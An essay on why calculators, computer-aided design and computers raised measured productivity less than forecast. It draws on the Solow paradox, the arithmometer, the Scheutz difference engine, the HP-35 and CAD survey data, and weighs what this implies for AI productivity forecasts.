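# Why calculators, computer-aided design and computers often raised productivity less than predicted, and what this implies for AI

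## How a faster tool is supposed to raise productivity

In the 1970s and 1980s, spending on computers rose fast while measured productivity growth stayed low. Economists call this the productivity paradox, and it is the best-known case of a more general pattern. Electronic calculators, computer-aided design (CAD, meaning drawing, modelling and checking designs on a computer) and office computers each made particular tasks much faster, and people who had seen them used often expected skilled workers' output to rise by a similar factor. Measured gains were often smaller, and some came late or never. Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) often start from the same kind of evidence, a tool that finishes a task in a fraction of the usual time.

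The paradox became famous through a sentence by Robert Solow, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." It appeared in *We'd Better Watch Out* (Solow, 1987), his July 1987 review of *Manufacturing Matters* by Stephen Cohen and John Zysman for the New York Times Book Review. Cohen and Zysman believed that programmable automation had revolutionized manufacturing and that American industry had failed to profit from it. They added that they did not need to show a break in productivity growth, since any break would depend on how effectively firms used the new machines. Solow called this a cop-out and wrote that what everyone felt to be a technological revolution had come with slower productivity growth everywhere, including Japan.

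Triplett (1998) pointed out in *The Solow Productivity Paradox* that that sentence combines two questions. People who quote it may be asking why output did not grow faster as firms bought more computers, or whether computers would end the general slowdown in productivity that began around 1973, which economists had not explained. The economist Zvi Griliches, whom Triplett quotes, called the slowdown "a problem, but not a computer problem". If Griliches was right, computers could have raised output as much as anyone hoped while something else reduced the total, and we cannot rule that out from national figures alone.

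### Two measures of productivity

Labour productivity is output per hour worked, adjusted for price changes. For example, the staff of an imaginary drawing office work 20,000 hours in a year and sell $2 million worth of drawings, or $100 an hour. The next year they work the same hours and sell $2.163 million worth. Prices have risen by 3%, so at the first year's prices the office has produced $2.1 million worth, or $105 an hour. Its labour productivity has risen by 5%. The official American figures, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), are calculated the same way and include the hours of employees, the self-employed and unpaid family workers.

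Now suppose the office managed its extra 5% partly by buying equipment, so that it had the use of 10% more capital than before. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital does not account for. To find it, economists weight the growth of each input by its share of costs. With wages at 70% of the office's costs and capital at 30%, the sum is:

TFP growth = 5% − (0.7 × 0%) − (0.3 × 10%) = 2%

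Of the five points of growth in output per hour, three came from giving people more equipment. The other two are growth in TFP, which might reflect a better method, a better layout of the work, or a measurement error. TFP is a remainder that nobody observes directly, and the Congressional Research Service's *Productivity Growth* (2025), a briefing for the US Congress, warns that any error in measuring labour or capital ends up in it.

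The two measures can give quite different results for the same years. American output per hour grew by 1.1% a year from 1973 to 1981, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contributions to labor productivity growth*. More capital per hour contributed 1.0 percentage point of that, a more skilled workforce contributed 0.1, and TFP (listed there under its older name, multifactor productivity) contributed nothing.

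The difference matters for computers because a firm that buys them is adding capital. If it buys them only because they have become cheap, and uses them in place of other inputs, its labour productivity should rise while its TFP stays the same. Triplett thinks Solow must have meant TFP. The choice of measure matters little for the paradox, since both slowed sharply after 1973.

### From a faster task to a richer economy

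Cohen and Zysman said that the result depends on effective use. That caveat explained nothing by itself, but it becomes more useful if we split it into separate conditions and quantify each one.

A hypothetical firm employs 100 engineers, who each work a 40-hour week. A vendor shows them a program that does structural calculations three times as fast as their present method. Its productivity ratio, which is a worker's hourly output with the tool divided by hourly output without it, is 3:1. One engineer concludes that the firm will soon produce three times as much work. Using only invented numbers, the table shows how that forecast shrinks.

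| Condition | Assumption | Gain in output per hour |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast | 3:1 for everyone, all week | 200% |
| Adoption | 50 of the 100 engineers use the program | 100% |
| Speed in daily use | 2:1 instead of 3:1 | 50% |
| Task share | Calculation takes 16 of the 40 hours | 12.5% |
| Use of the time saved | Half goes into work that clients pay for | 6.3% |
| Organisation | Half of the extra work gets through checking | 3.1% |
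| Weight in the economy | Such firms produce 2% of national output | 0.06% nationally |
| Statistics | Half of the gain is quality that price indexes miss | 0.03% nationally, as recorded |

Adoption means fairly intensive use. If a firm buys licences for 100 engineers and 50 of them never open the program, adoption is at most 50%.

A tool is slower in the office than in a demonstration because the vendor picks a suitable problem, prepares the data and has practised. An engineer at work has to enter the data, check the answer and redo the run after a typing error. Triplett gives the example of typing a letter, which takes a computer, some software and a person. The person is often the bottleneck, so increasingly powerful computers did not help people type letters appreciably faster.

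Task share, the fraction of the job's time that the tool can speed up, cuts the gain by the largest factor of any condition inside the firm. It reduces the gain to a quarter, from 50% to 12.5%, while each of the other conditions halves it. Each user now spends 8 hours a week on calculations that used to take 16, but meetings, site visits and letters to clients take as long as before, so she finishes the old 40-hour week's work in 32 hours. If she fills the other 8 hours with the same mix of work, she produces 40/32, or 1.25 times, as much as before. Her output rises by 25%, but the firm's rises by 12.5% because half of its engineers work as they did before.

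But she may not fill the 8 hours that way. She may try six versions of a beam where she used to try two, without the client paying more for the extra versions, or she may go home on time. The Congressional Research Service notes that workers who use AI informally may take the time they save as "on-the-job leisure", which leaves the firm's output unchanged. The firm could instead keep its output steady and cut hours. Its labour productivity would then rise, but whether the country gets richer depends on what the people who leave do next. If they stay out of work, national output per hour rises without any increase in national output.

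The organisational condition is easy to overlook in a demonstration. Suppose a new tool lets a firm produce designs faster, but one senior partner has to check and sign each one and has no more time to do so than before. The extra designs will wait until the firm trains a second checker or changes its rules. Economists call the spending on training, new procedures, data and reorganisation that a tool needs before it can raise productivity "complementary investment". This investment takes time and uses working hours that, in the meantime, produce nothing for sale.

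By now the firm's gain is about 3%. Firms of this sort make up only 2% of the invented economy, so national output per hour rises by about 0.06%. This rise happens once, so if adoption takes ten years, the program adds about 0.006 percentage points a year to national growth over that decade and nothing afterwards. For growth to stay higher, the tool has to keep improving or people have to keep finding new uses for it.

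Finally, statisticians have to count the result. The headline US productivity figure covers nonfarm business, which made up about 76% of gross domestic product (GDP) in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. It leaves out general government and nonprofit institutions, so software that halves the paperwork in a tax office or a charity hospital does not directly raise it. Some business output is hard even to define. Triplett mentions finance and insurance, which were also among the heaviest buyers of computers. If engineers deliver a better bridge design at the old price, the improvement counts only if statisticians adjust the price index for quality.

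Each of these conditions can shrink a gain by less than it does in this example. Suppose the same firm has a tool that everyone uses, that keeps its 3:1 speed in daily work and that covers 36 of the 40 hours. The old week's work now takes 16 hours. If the firm sells all the time its engineers save, and the checking keeps up, it produces two and a half times as much as before. Reorganisation can even add to a gain when it lets a firm offer work it could not have taken on with the old methods. How much of the gain remains depends on the values for the particular tool, and a demonstration measures only one of them.

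### What people mean when they say a tool failed

Suppose that ten years after a tool's arrival the national figures look the same as before. Several quite different histories could lie behind that.

The tool may have produced no gain, because it saved little time or because fixing and relearning it took as much time as it saved. Triplett lists abandoned computer projects among the anecdotes that support this explanation. The gain may be delayed while firms retrain workers and reorganize. It may be smaller than predicted, perhaps because the tool is a minor part of the economy. When Triplett wrote, computers made up roughly 2% or less of the American capital stock. Or the full gain may have come in a form that nobody measured, such as convenience or better quality.

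Distinguishing no gain from a late gain or a smaller one than predicted takes different kinds of evidence. Comparing similar workers with and without the tool can separate no gain from a small one. A late gain looks like no gain until it appears, so advice to wait is of little use unless it includes how long to wait or what should change first. A gain is "smaller" only relative to a forecast, and a tool that adds 3% when its vendor promised 200% may still have been a good purchase.

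In Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn't Technology Sped Up Productivity?*, the economist Chad Syverson tested the idea that American productivity growth only appeared to slow after 2004 because statistics miss the value of free online services. He calculated that GDP in 2017 would have been about $3 trillion higher if growth had kept its earlier pace. The largest estimate he found of what such technologies were worth to consumers was about $850 billion, part of which GDP already includes, and most estimates were between $100 billion and $200 billion. He also calculated that for the missing $3 trillion to have come from the information technology industries, their output per hour would have had to grow by 415% between 2004 and 2015, compared with a measured 80%.

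More generally, Syverson argues that statistics have always missed some output, so poor measurement can explain a slowdown only if it got worse at about the time growth slowed. He saw no sign that it had. This is a strong argument against missing output explaining the whole slowdown, but particular tools may still have brought benefits that no one recorded.

### American productivity growth since 1947

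The official record for nonfarm business falls into stretches of faster and slower growth.

| Period | Average growth in output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| 1947–1973 | 2.8% |
| 1973–1995 | 1.4% |
| 1995–2004 | 2.9% |
| 2005–2018 | 1.4% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |

The top row comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Average annual rate of change of productivity growth*. Its 1973–1995 figure averages the rates for three shorter periods in that series, none of them above 1.5%. The next two rows average the yearly rates in the bureau's *Labor productivity growth* series, and the last row comes from its November 2026 release. Statisticians revise these numbers for years, so differences of 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points between periods are not meaningful.

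Output per hour doubles in about 25 years if it grows 2.8% a year, but takes about 50 years at 1.4%.

Solow was writing in the middle of a long period of slow productivity growth. Eight years after his review, growth began to pick up, and it averaged twice the old rate for a decade. Someone judging computers in 1990 would have found no gain, while someone judging them in 2004 could have found a late one, provided computers caused the faster growth. Growth then slowed again, while smartphones and fast internet connections spread.

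In a Chicago Booth essay, Syverson compares this sequence with the spread of the electric motor and the internal-combustion engine. From about 1890, output per hour grew slowly for 25 years, then at around 3% a year for a decade, then slowly again until a later second surge. This gives him hope that information technology will bring another surge too. But two episodes are weak evidence for a general rule, and he says a second surge is possible but not assured.

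The current figure of 2.2% is well above the rate of the 2010s and equal to the average since 1947. Part of the record since 2019 is hard to interpret because productivity jumped and then fell back during the Covid pandemic. *Understanding AI and Productivity* (Syverson, 2026) attributes most of that to changes in who was working and how fully firms used their capacity. *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (Abdelrahman and Foerster, 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, finds that labour productivity has climbed since 2022 but TFP has not yet followed, as would happen if the drawing office bought its equipment but found no better way of working. It concludes that the evidence for a new period of fast growth is not strong so far, but notes that the signals were similarly mixed early in the 1990s surge.

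## How quickly calculators spread, and why the speed varied

Calculators could not raise productivity until people used them, and machines that did much the same job spread at very different speeds. Charles Xavier Thomas de Colmar, a French insurance director, patented a calculating machine in 1820, and by 1878 he and his successors had sold about 1,500. In 1972 the American electronics company Hewlett-Packard (HP) released a pocket calculator for engineers and sold more than 300,000 in three and a half years. Because the world had far more engineers by then, people's reasons for buying or hesitating are easier to compare than the sales totals.

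### The arithmometer

Thomas called his machine the arithmometer. In its mature form, the user sets a number with sliders and turns a crank, and each turn adds the number to a total on a row of dials. To multiply by 25, she turns the crank five times, shifts the dials one place and turns the crank twice more.

Thomas himself caused part of the long delay. *Making the arithmometer count* (Johnston, 1997) found no sign that he promoted the machine in the more than 20 years after the first favourable reports, and dates regular production from about 1850. Even then, sales grew slowly. The figures below, from a French report of 1878, agree reasonably well with the serial numbers on surviving machines.

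| Period | Machines sold | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1865 | 500 | about 33, counting from 1850 |
| 1865–1870 | 300 | 60 |
| 1870–1875 | 400 | 80 |
| 1875–1878 | 300 | 100 |

G.-A. Hirn, an engineer who had used an arithmometer since 1855 and often showed it to friends, wrote down their reactions in 1863. After their initial amazement, they asked whether it would break, whether it was harder to learn than pen and paper, and whether its users would forget how to calculate. They also asked how it could replace the slide rule, a pocket-sized ruler with a sliding middle strip that multiplies by adding lengths. Everyone finally asked the price, which put most of them off.

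In 1856 a machine that gave ten-figure results cost 250 francs, and a 16-figure one cost 500. The English engineer Henry Brunel paid £12 for his in 1866, or about 300 francs. Hirn thought a large workshop could halve the price by making the machine in quantity. An 1854 report estimated that an order for 10,000 would cut it from 300 francs to less than 100, but nobody placed such an order. Because Thomas sold so few machines, his workers built them one at a time by hand, which kept prices high and sales low. Low sales also held back improvements. When British officials asked for a better-built machine in the 1870s, the makers replied that demand was too limited for them to change anything.

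Thomas had expected to sell to banks and counting houses. In 1872 his London agent printed a list of customers that included 33 organisations and 40 individuals and firms, and 17 of them were insurance offices. Actuaries, who work out premiums and the value of policies, had long runs of similar multiplications to do. They still had to rearrange their work to suit the machine, and from the 1860s they published many articles on how to do it.

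In 1877 the Prudential, a London insurer, revalued about 2.5 million policies, which took 300 clerks six months and 4,635,894 calculations. The clerks used 24 arithmometers, and the company's secretary, Henry Harben, said the work would have been impossible without them. But in one month of that year 12 machines needed repairs. Operators and machines both made mistakes, so the clerks typically did each calculation on two machines and compared the answers. If an arithmometer multiplied three times as fast as a clerk with a pen (an invented figure), doing every calculation twice would reduce the productivity ratio from 3:1 to 1.5:1.

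Some machines gave wrong answers without jamming, which was worse because the user had no warning. Brunel traced one such fault to a worn part that failed only when the carriage was in one position. He sent machines to his friends, took back damaged ones for repair and had his instrument maker alter new ones before delivery. Several of the engineers on the 1872 list were his friends or correspondents. The machine was less attractive to buyers who didn't have this kind of help, even at the same price.

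American scientists were slower still. *American Scientists and Calculating Machines* (Kidwell, 1990) covers the years 1865 to 1920 and attributes the adoption of calculators to individuals who were fascinated by the new devices. Columbia University bought arithmometers and the later Brunsviga machines as novelties, and its astronomers then put them to work. The New York Meteorological Observatory used comptometers, which were key-operated adding machines, to average large numbers of weather records. By 1914, 94 years after Thomas's patent, calculating machines were an accepted tool at institutions such as the National Bureau of Standards.

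### The difference engine at the General Register Office

Britain's General Register Office (GRO), which kept the national statistics of births and deaths, first tried a much more ambitious machine, a difference engine, which fills in tables by repeated addition. Its chief statistician, William Farr, wanted one for the life tables he was preparing, which show how many people survive to each age and are the basis for pricing annuities and life insurance.

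The squares 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 show how that works. The gaps between them are 3, 5, 7 and 9, each 2 larger than the one before. The next gap must be 11, so addition alone gives the next square, 25 + 11 = 36. The same method works for cubes and higher powers, with more layers of gaps. It also works approximately for other tables, such as logarithms, but only over short stretches. The operator then has to enter new starting values.

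The English mathematician Charles Babbage had designed such an engine but never finished it. Georg Scheutz, a Stockholm printer who read about the design in 1834, built one with his son Edvard. Their engine also pressed its results into moulds for printing plates, so that no typesetter could introduce mistakes. *P. G. Scheutz, Publicist, Author, Scientific Mechanician, and Edvard Scheutz, Engineer* (1947) reprints a note from their book of sample tables. In it, they promised that the next machine could easily produce twenty pages while a compositor set the type for one, and said it would be "vain" to reprint existing tables any other way.

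The GRO bought the next machine for £1,200 and received it in 1859. Farr published his tables in 1864. According to History of Information's *William Farr Publishes the First Instances of a Printing Calculator*, the machine set only 28 of the 600 pages of tables by itself and parts of another 216. Compositors set the remaining 356 by hand. The government's printers estimated that even if the machine had set the whole book, it would have saved only 10% of typesetting costs.

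Farr admired the engine, but wrote that it "required incessant attention". His staff had to enter the starting differences, check the output and fix the mechanism when it slipped. The Computer History Museum's *Georg & Edvard Scheutz* calls the machine temperamental and says it lacked the safeguards against mechanical error that Babbage had designed.

The computer pioneer Maurice Wilkes disagreed. In *Babbage's Expectations for his Engines* (1991), he argued that the Scheutz engine did what its makers intended and failed anyway. It performed only the last stage of making a table. Someone still had to calculate accurate values at wide intervals and work out their differences before the engine could fill in the entries between. Wilkes suspected that the engine had too few uses, or that people found it more trouble than it was worth. I find 28 pages out of 600 hard to reconcile with a machine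 that worked as intended, so I give the breakdowns more weight than he did. But his argument about the earlier stages would apply even to a perfect engine.

The GRO put the engine into storage. According to History of Information, GRO staff calculated with logarithms until 1911, but Treasury letters that Johnston cites show that the office bought arithmometers in 1870, 1872, 1873 and 1877. These cost about £20 each, so the GRO could have bought about 60 of them for the price of the engine.

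### The HP-35

By the early 1970s engineers could use computers for large calculations, but they still used slide rules for quick answers. A slide rule gave about three significant figures, and users had to keep track of the decimal point in their heads. HP's new HP-35 calculator gave ten figures and handled logarithms and trigonometry. *The 'Powerful Pocketful'* (Whitney, Rodé and Tung, 1972), an article by its designers in HP's own journal, predicted that the slide rule might soon be retired.

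HP's market researchers had expected much less. Before HP launched the calculator at $395, co-founder Bill Hewlett commissioned a study from the research institute SRI. One of the HP team, in an account held by the Computer History Museum (2011), remembered the verdict as "couldn't be priced". Bill Waters, who ran the focus groups, told HP Phenom (2009), a blog about the company's history, that everyone loved the little balsa-wood model but not at more than $200.

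The most optimistic forecast was about 1,000 sales a month, according to the HP Memory Project, and actual sales soon passed 10,000. Hewlett had calculated that HP would break even at 10,000 sales in the first year. HPE's *HP-35 Handheld Scientific Calculator*, the company's own account, gives first-year sales of 100,000, while *Stacks, 'Pacs', and User Hacks* (2019), a museum study of pocket calculators, gives 50,000. Both figures are several times the most optimistic forecast. HP says it sold more than 300,000 in the first three years.

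Calculators replaced the slide rule quickly. Keuffel & Esser, a leading American manufacturer, shipped its last slide rules within three years of the HP-35's launch, according to *Calculators Built on Microchips Doomed Slide Rules*, an article in the construction trade magazine ENR. But not every engineer took to calculators immediately. In the University of Minnesota's *Slip sliding away*, one former student recalls waiting a few years to buy a scientific calculator because he saw no need for it in most work. Another found a slide rule far faster than an early HP calculator, whose unusual way of entering sums he never got used to.

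The HP-35 cost $395, which ENR equates with several weeks' pay for a young engineer. One of the Minnesota graduates had paid $25 for a good slide rule in 1962. But an engineer could buy an HP-35 without asking a manager, and many large employers wanted it too. General Electric asked for a quote on 20,000, according to Hackaday's *Shirt Pocket Slide Rule* (2018). Competition then brought prices down. Texas Instruments' SR-50 did nearly everything the HP-35 did for less than half the price, according to the Computer History Museum's *Power in Your Pocket*.

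HP's calculator also fitted a job that already existed. HP sold it as an "electronic slide rule" to people who calculated sines and logarithms every day and only had to learn which keys to press. Nobody else had to change how they worked. An engineer who bought one on Saturday could use it at work on Monday and write the same kind of numbers on the same sheets for the same colleagues, who might not even notice.

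HP, the museums and the trade press counted calculators sold, but they didn't measure engineers' output before and after they adopted calculators, and I know of no study that did. The gain was probably modest. If an engineer spent 10% of her week on a slide rule and the new calculator was three times as fast, her output would rise by only about 7%, because calculation took up so little of her time. John Voeller of the engineering firm Black & Veatch told ENR that calculators should not get credit for abilities that mainframe computers already had. In his view, calculators put those abilities in the hands of more people.

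Some of the benefit may also have been fewer mistakes, which output figures can easily miss. HP's advertising stressed accuracy more than speed. The HP-35's fast adoption is good evidence that people liked it, but not of how much more they got done.

### Calculators in schools

Teachers had to decide what students should be able to do without a calculator, a question that working engineers could mostly ignore. In the University of Houston's *A Failure to Adapt*, engineering professor John Lienhard recalls worrying in 1972 that students who used the new calculators would never learn to use slide rules. He adds that he was right, and that later nobody would have thought of teaching slide rules.

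Teachers could slow the spread of calculators by restricting them in exams. One Minnesota graduate remembers that in about 1975 his physics professors allowed calculators for homework but not in tests, because only well-off students could afford them. The next year they relaxed the ban and "everyone brought calculators to tests". Another graduate, who had studied civil engineering in India, recalls that his examiners allowed only slide rules for calculation.

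Professional bodies were more enthusiastic about calculators than many classroom teachers were. In 1980 the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics, the main American association, recommended that schools take full advantage of calculators at every grade level. The usual objection was the one Hirn had heard in 1863, that people who use a machine forget how to calculate. By the 1980s researchers had tested this claim many times.

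Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart pooled 79 studies in 1986 and found that students who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching generally became better at pencil-and-paper work. The exception was fourth grade (ages nine to ten), where sustained use seemed to hold back average students. Aimee Ellington combined 54 studies in 2003 and found that calculators improved students' skills when teachers used them in both lessons and tests. When tests excluded calculators, the results were mixed, but she found no harm. Hirn's friends were mostly wrong, though the fourth-grade result suggests that the starting age matters. Ellington's results also mean that a school will see less of whatever benefit calculators bring if it bans them from its tests.

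### Which differences mattered

The arithmometer and the HP-35 came from different centuries and differed in price, size and reliability, so comparing the two cannot show which difference mattered most. Some narrower comparisons hold more of these factors constant.

Banks and insurers could buy the same arithmometer at the same price, with the same risk of a broken spring, but insurers became the prominent customers, probably because they had more long calculations to do. Whether a tool is worth its price depends on how much work it can take over. This may also explain why SRI's focus groups were wrong. People who handle a wooden model for an hour have little idea how much they would pay to stop using a slide rule every day.

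The GRO is a useful test of how much reliability mattered, because it used both arithmometers and a difference engine. Its arithmometers were noisy and often needed repairs, yet it kept buying them, so unreliability alone did not put the office off. It retired the difference engine after one large book. Failures are easier to tolerate when machines are cheap and people use them separately. A clerk whose arithmometer broke could borrow another or go back to pen and paper, but a fault in the only difference engine stopped both the calculating and the making of plates.

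The Minnesota physics tests isolate the effect of rules better than the other evidence here, although calculator prices were falling at the same time and the account relies on one man's memory. Students already had calculators and knew how to use them. They left them at home on test days because of a rule, but a year later they were bringing them.

The need to learn new skills slowed adoption less when people could learn alone. The HP-35's keys took some practice, but an engineer could keep using her slide rule while she learned. Actuaries had to work out new methods before they benefited from the arithmometer, but once one of them published a method, others could copy it. In 1872, a telegraph engineer presented a paper on electrical calculations that drew on the actuaries' work.

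I think the most important difference between the HP-35 and the Scheutz engine is how much each depended on other people. The engine needed a government grant, a mathematician to prepare the differences, an operator to tend it and printers willing to use its plates. The HP-35 needed one engineer with $395. AI chatbots are like the HP-35 because one person can start using one alone. Design drawings are harder for one person to change, because colleagues, contractors and clients all have to work from them.

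## How much faster computer-aided design made drawing

Hewlett-Packard counted the calculators it sold but didn't measure how much more work engineers did with them. CAD systems cost far more than calculators, so managers wanted evidence that they were worth the money, and many firms compared how long a drawing took by hand and with CAD.

Drafters turn the designs of engineers and architects into finished drawings. Before computer-aided design, they worked by hand at a board with a T-square, a triangle, a pencil and an eraser. They had templates for some common symbols but drew most things from scratch, so if a façade had forty identical windows, they had to draw each one. To reuse an old drawing with a few changes, a drafter often had to redraw the whole sheet.

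CAD automated line drawing, lettering and, above all, copying. *The Impact of Electronics on the International Economic Setting* (Kaplinsky, 1982), a study for the UN Industrial Development Organization, describes the systems on sale in about 1980. A typical system ran on a minicomputer, a mid-sized machine that served three to eight terminals. The operator chose commands from a tablet covered in labelled squares and watched the drawing appear on a screen. A plotter drew the result on paper, and the computer stored a copy on disc or tape that could be retrieved and changed later.

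Drawing-board equipment cost about $2,000 per person. A terminal on a minicomputer system cost about $70,000 including software, and even a basic drafting machine with its own small computer cost $30,000 to $50,000. The average system from Computervision, a leading vendor, sold for about $347,000 in 1980. Many buyers, especially in the United States, ran their terminals for more than one shift a day to spread the cost.

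### Why 3:1 was a poor forecast

Kaplinsky visited 24 firms that used CAD, most of them in Britain. Fourteen gave him an average productivity ratio, typically about 3:1. A chip designer and an oil exploration company reported 2:1, while a maker of electric motors reported 6.6:1.

The differences between tasks within a single firm were much larger. Most users felt that a new drawing was seldom any quicker on the screen than on the drawing board. Changes to an existing drawing, however, were often more than 20 times as fast on the computer, and one firm calculated a ratio of 100:1. When one user needed a biscuit-making machine in a different size, the computer rescaled every part almost instantly, whereas doing this by hand took many hours of routine calculation. Firms that designed process plants made many changes, revising some drawings 8 to 12 times.

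An average speedup across such different tasks describes the firm that calculated it and can badly mislead another firm. Suppose new drawings take as long with CAD as by hand, but changes are 20 times as fast. The three imaginary firms below each have drawing work that would take 100 hours by hand.

| Firm | New drawings, by hand | Changes, by hand | Total with CAD | Productivity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
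| A | 30 hours | 70 hours | 30 + 3.5 = 33.5 hours | 3.0:1 |
| B | 80 hours | 20 hours | 80 + 1 = 81 hours | 1.2:1 |
| C | 10 hours | 90 hours | 10 + 4.5 = 14.5 hours | 6.9:1 |

If firm B buys a system because of firm A's results, it will expect to save about 67 hours in every 100 but will save 19, even though its equipment and operators are as good as firm A's. On these assumptions, differences in the mix of work could by themselves produce every average that Kaplinsky's users reported. The share of hours spent on new drawings would only have to vary between about 11% and 47%.

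The mix could also decide whether a system paid for itself. Kaplinsky considered a cheap terminal that cost $50,000, including office space and a share of a plotter, paid off over three years at 15% interest. He found that at 3:1, on a single shift, it was worth buying if a drafter cost the firm more than $11,000 a year. The repayments come to about $21,900 a year, and an operator who does the work of three people saves the firm two salaries. In firm B, the operator saves less than a quarter of a salary, so the terminal would break even only if a drafter cost more than $90,000 a year.

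A firm's mix of new and modified drawings also changes over time. When the system arrives, it holds no drawings to modify, so early work is nearly all new. The ratio should rise as the firm builds up a library of parts and old designs.

Kaplinsky's figures probably overstate what CAD would have done for a typical firm. He took his lists of users from the vendors, and although he deliberately included some particularly unsuccessful users, his sample has no firms that had looked at CAD and decided it did not suit their work. The users also worked out their own ratios, often after spending hundreds of thousands of dollars on the equipment.

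Part of the gain may have come from people working more continuously. Managers complained to Kaplinsky that drafters at drawing boards spent only about 30% of their time drawing, and much of the rest talking. Work at a terminal was more solitary, and the software prompted operators to keep going. If operators drew for 60% of their time (a hypothetical figure), they would produce twice as many drawings even if each one took as long as before. A measured productivity ratio of 3:1 would then mean that drawing itself was only 1.5 times as fast.

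Counting drawings could also overstate the gain. A British firm close to bankruptcy needed a redesigned product within a year and estimated that drafting it by hand would take 12 person-years. It bought a two-terminal system, and three designers produced 8,000 drawings in the first year, about 6.7 times the manual office's rate of roughly 400 per person. But at the manual rate, 12 person-years would have yielded only 4,800 drawings, so the designers apparently made many that they would not have made by hand. If they finished the job in that year, they did 12 person-years of work in three, which is 4 times the manual rate.

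### Gains expected and gains achieved

For *Improving the Productivity of Engineering and Manufacturing Using CAD/CAM Mechanical Engineering Applications* (1981), the market-research firm INPUT, whose clients included both buyers and vendors of computers, interviewed 76 organisations that used CAD and made or designed things such as pumps, trucks and aircraft. On average, they said they had expected a productivity gain of 218% and achieved 237%, or about 3.4:1.

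Most CAD users gained less than they expected, even though the average gain of 237% exceeded the forecast of 218%. A few users reported gains of more than 1,000%, which pulled up the average. For example, if nine firms each gain 150% and a tenth gains 1,020%, the average is 237%, but nine of the ten fall well short of 218%. The median would have been more useful to a firm deciding whether to buy CAD.

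Despite this, 65 of the 74 users who answered the question said their system had met or exceeded their expectations overall. They may have valued benefits not measured in hours per drawing, such as better designs. They may also have been reluctant to criticize an expensive system they could not easily replace, as INPUT suspected of the electronics firms in the same series.

The companion volume, *Architectural/Engineering Applications* (1981), allows users' results to be compared with vendors' claims. Auto-trol, a CAD vendor, had timed one drawing at 35 hours by hand and 4.5 hours on its system, a ratio of 7.8:1. The developers of a British program for detailing reinforced concrete claimed up to 24:1. The 39 American users in INPUT's survey had expected 3.2:1 on average and reported 3.6:1, with individual results from just over 1:1 to 7:1. For drafting alone they averaged about 6:1, not far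 below Auto-trol's figure. The overall average was lower because people also used the terminals for engineering analysis and early design, where gains were smaller and harder to measure.

These users had modest expectations, but they measured productivity in a way that favoured the system. They left out the labour of setting it up and adjusted for the inexperience of new operators during roughly the first six months. Their 3.6:1 ratio therefore applies to trained operators using a system that already works.

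The gain from CAD depended on who used it. One large firm in the southeastern United States let any engineer or architect use CAD. The gain for these users was about 2:1, compared with 3.5:1 for specialists, because they did not spend enough time at the terminals to become as proficient.

Terminals also slowed down when many people shared the computer. A vendor could demonstrate a system with nobody else using it, but in daily work half of the users in mechanical design were dissatisfied with their system's response time. They began to lose patience at a delay of about two seconds. INPUT calculated that an architectural firm got the most for its money with eight terminals on one computer, but only if everyone was drafting. If people also ran engineering analyses, most systems could slow down significantly with more than four terminals.

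Productivity ratios were less useful to electronics firms. INPUT's *Electronic Engineering Applications* (1981) reports that most users thought CAD made them five to ten times as productive, but that they bought it mainly because they could not have designed their circuits otherwise. The most complex chips of the time contained hundreds of thousands of transistors, and there was no practical manual method of designing them to compare with CAD.

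### Learning curves

Mechanical CAD users told INPUT that operators needed about three weeks of initial training and around 20 weeks to become fully proficient. Electronics users said full proficiency took 28 weeks. Kaplinsky heard that most operators took about three months to match their speed at the drawing board, and that by the end of a year they were about as good as they would ever get.

A slow start can erase much of the first year's gain. Suppose a new operator works 25% below the manual level for three months, then reaches 2:1 at six months and 3:1 at twelve. If her productivity rises steadily between those points, she averages only about 1.8:1 for the first year, although a manager who measures it at the end of the year will report 3:1. If she stays at 3:1 for another year and then leaves, she averages about 2.4:1 over the two years. Such early departures were a real risk, since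 INPUT found that skilled operators changed jobs often in some industries and places.

A fully trained operator who draws three times as fast with computer-aided design cuts drawing time by two-thirds. If drawing takes 30% of a project's hours, the whole project takes only 20% fewer hours.

### Habits from the drawing board

When learning levels off, people may have mastered the tool, or they may have stopped looking for better ways to use it. Suresh Bhavnani watched staff use CAD in a federal architectural office for *Understanding and Assisting CAD Users in the Real World* (Bhavnani, Flemming and colleagues, 1995). The staff had stopped experimenting and were using the system inefficiently.

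Bhavnani and John (2000), in *The Strategic Use of Complex Computer Systems*, examined one of these users in detail, an architect with more than two years' experience of the program. His drawing showed ceiling panels overlapping 21 air vents, and he had to remove the panel lines inside each vent. He cut the lines one at a time, then went back and trimmed each cut end to the edge of the vent. The job took about half an hour. In the part the researchers analysed, he spent more than two minutes removing 11 short pieces of line from three vents. He spent about 20 seconds of that time making and correcting mistakes, and he left one line in the wrong place without noticing.

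He could instead have drawn a box, which the program called a fence, around each vent and deleted everything inside it at once. He had used the command on other jobs. Bhavnani and John modelled both methods by adding up standard times for small actions such as pointing and clicking, and predicted that the fence would have taken 71% less time. They also studied nine of his colleagues and estimated that better methods would have cut the time their tasks took by between 40% and 75%.

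A 71% saving is a ratio of 3.4:1. On this task, a better method on the same machine offered about as much improvement as CAD users reported from switching from drawing boards to CAD.

*From Sufficient to Efficient Usage* (Bhavnani and John, 1997) describes another experienced user, who had to draw two L-shaped pieces of concrete that were mirror images. He drew one, made a mirrored copy, and then filled both with the dots and triangles that represent concrete. The model predicts that he would have finished almost 40% sooner if he had drawn the first piece as a closed shape, which the program could fill automatically, and filled it before copying it.

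These savings are predictions for repetitive tasks, where shortcuts help most, so they are unlikely to hold over a whole working week. Bhavnani and John also cite one measured case, in which an experienced CAD user repeated a task after a short talk with an expert. He took 67.5% less time, though some of the saving may have come from having done the task before.

The architect's method would have made sense on paper, where a drafter who has to shorten ten lines can avoid switching repeatedly between eraser and pencil by erasing all ten before redrawing them. Bad technique on paper also leaves smudges that other people can see. A CAD drawing prints just as cleanly whichever method the user chose, so neither he nor his colleagues had any reason to notice the wasted time.

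The office gave its staff few chances to learn to use CAD better. Their manager had no CAD training, the staff regarded training as something people did once, and they had to send questions to the vendor through a coordinator who did not understand their problems. Of 26 CAD books that the researchers checked, only two taught more than how to use commands for simple tasks. The staff did care about speed, and one architect said, "Anything that saves time is of value to us."

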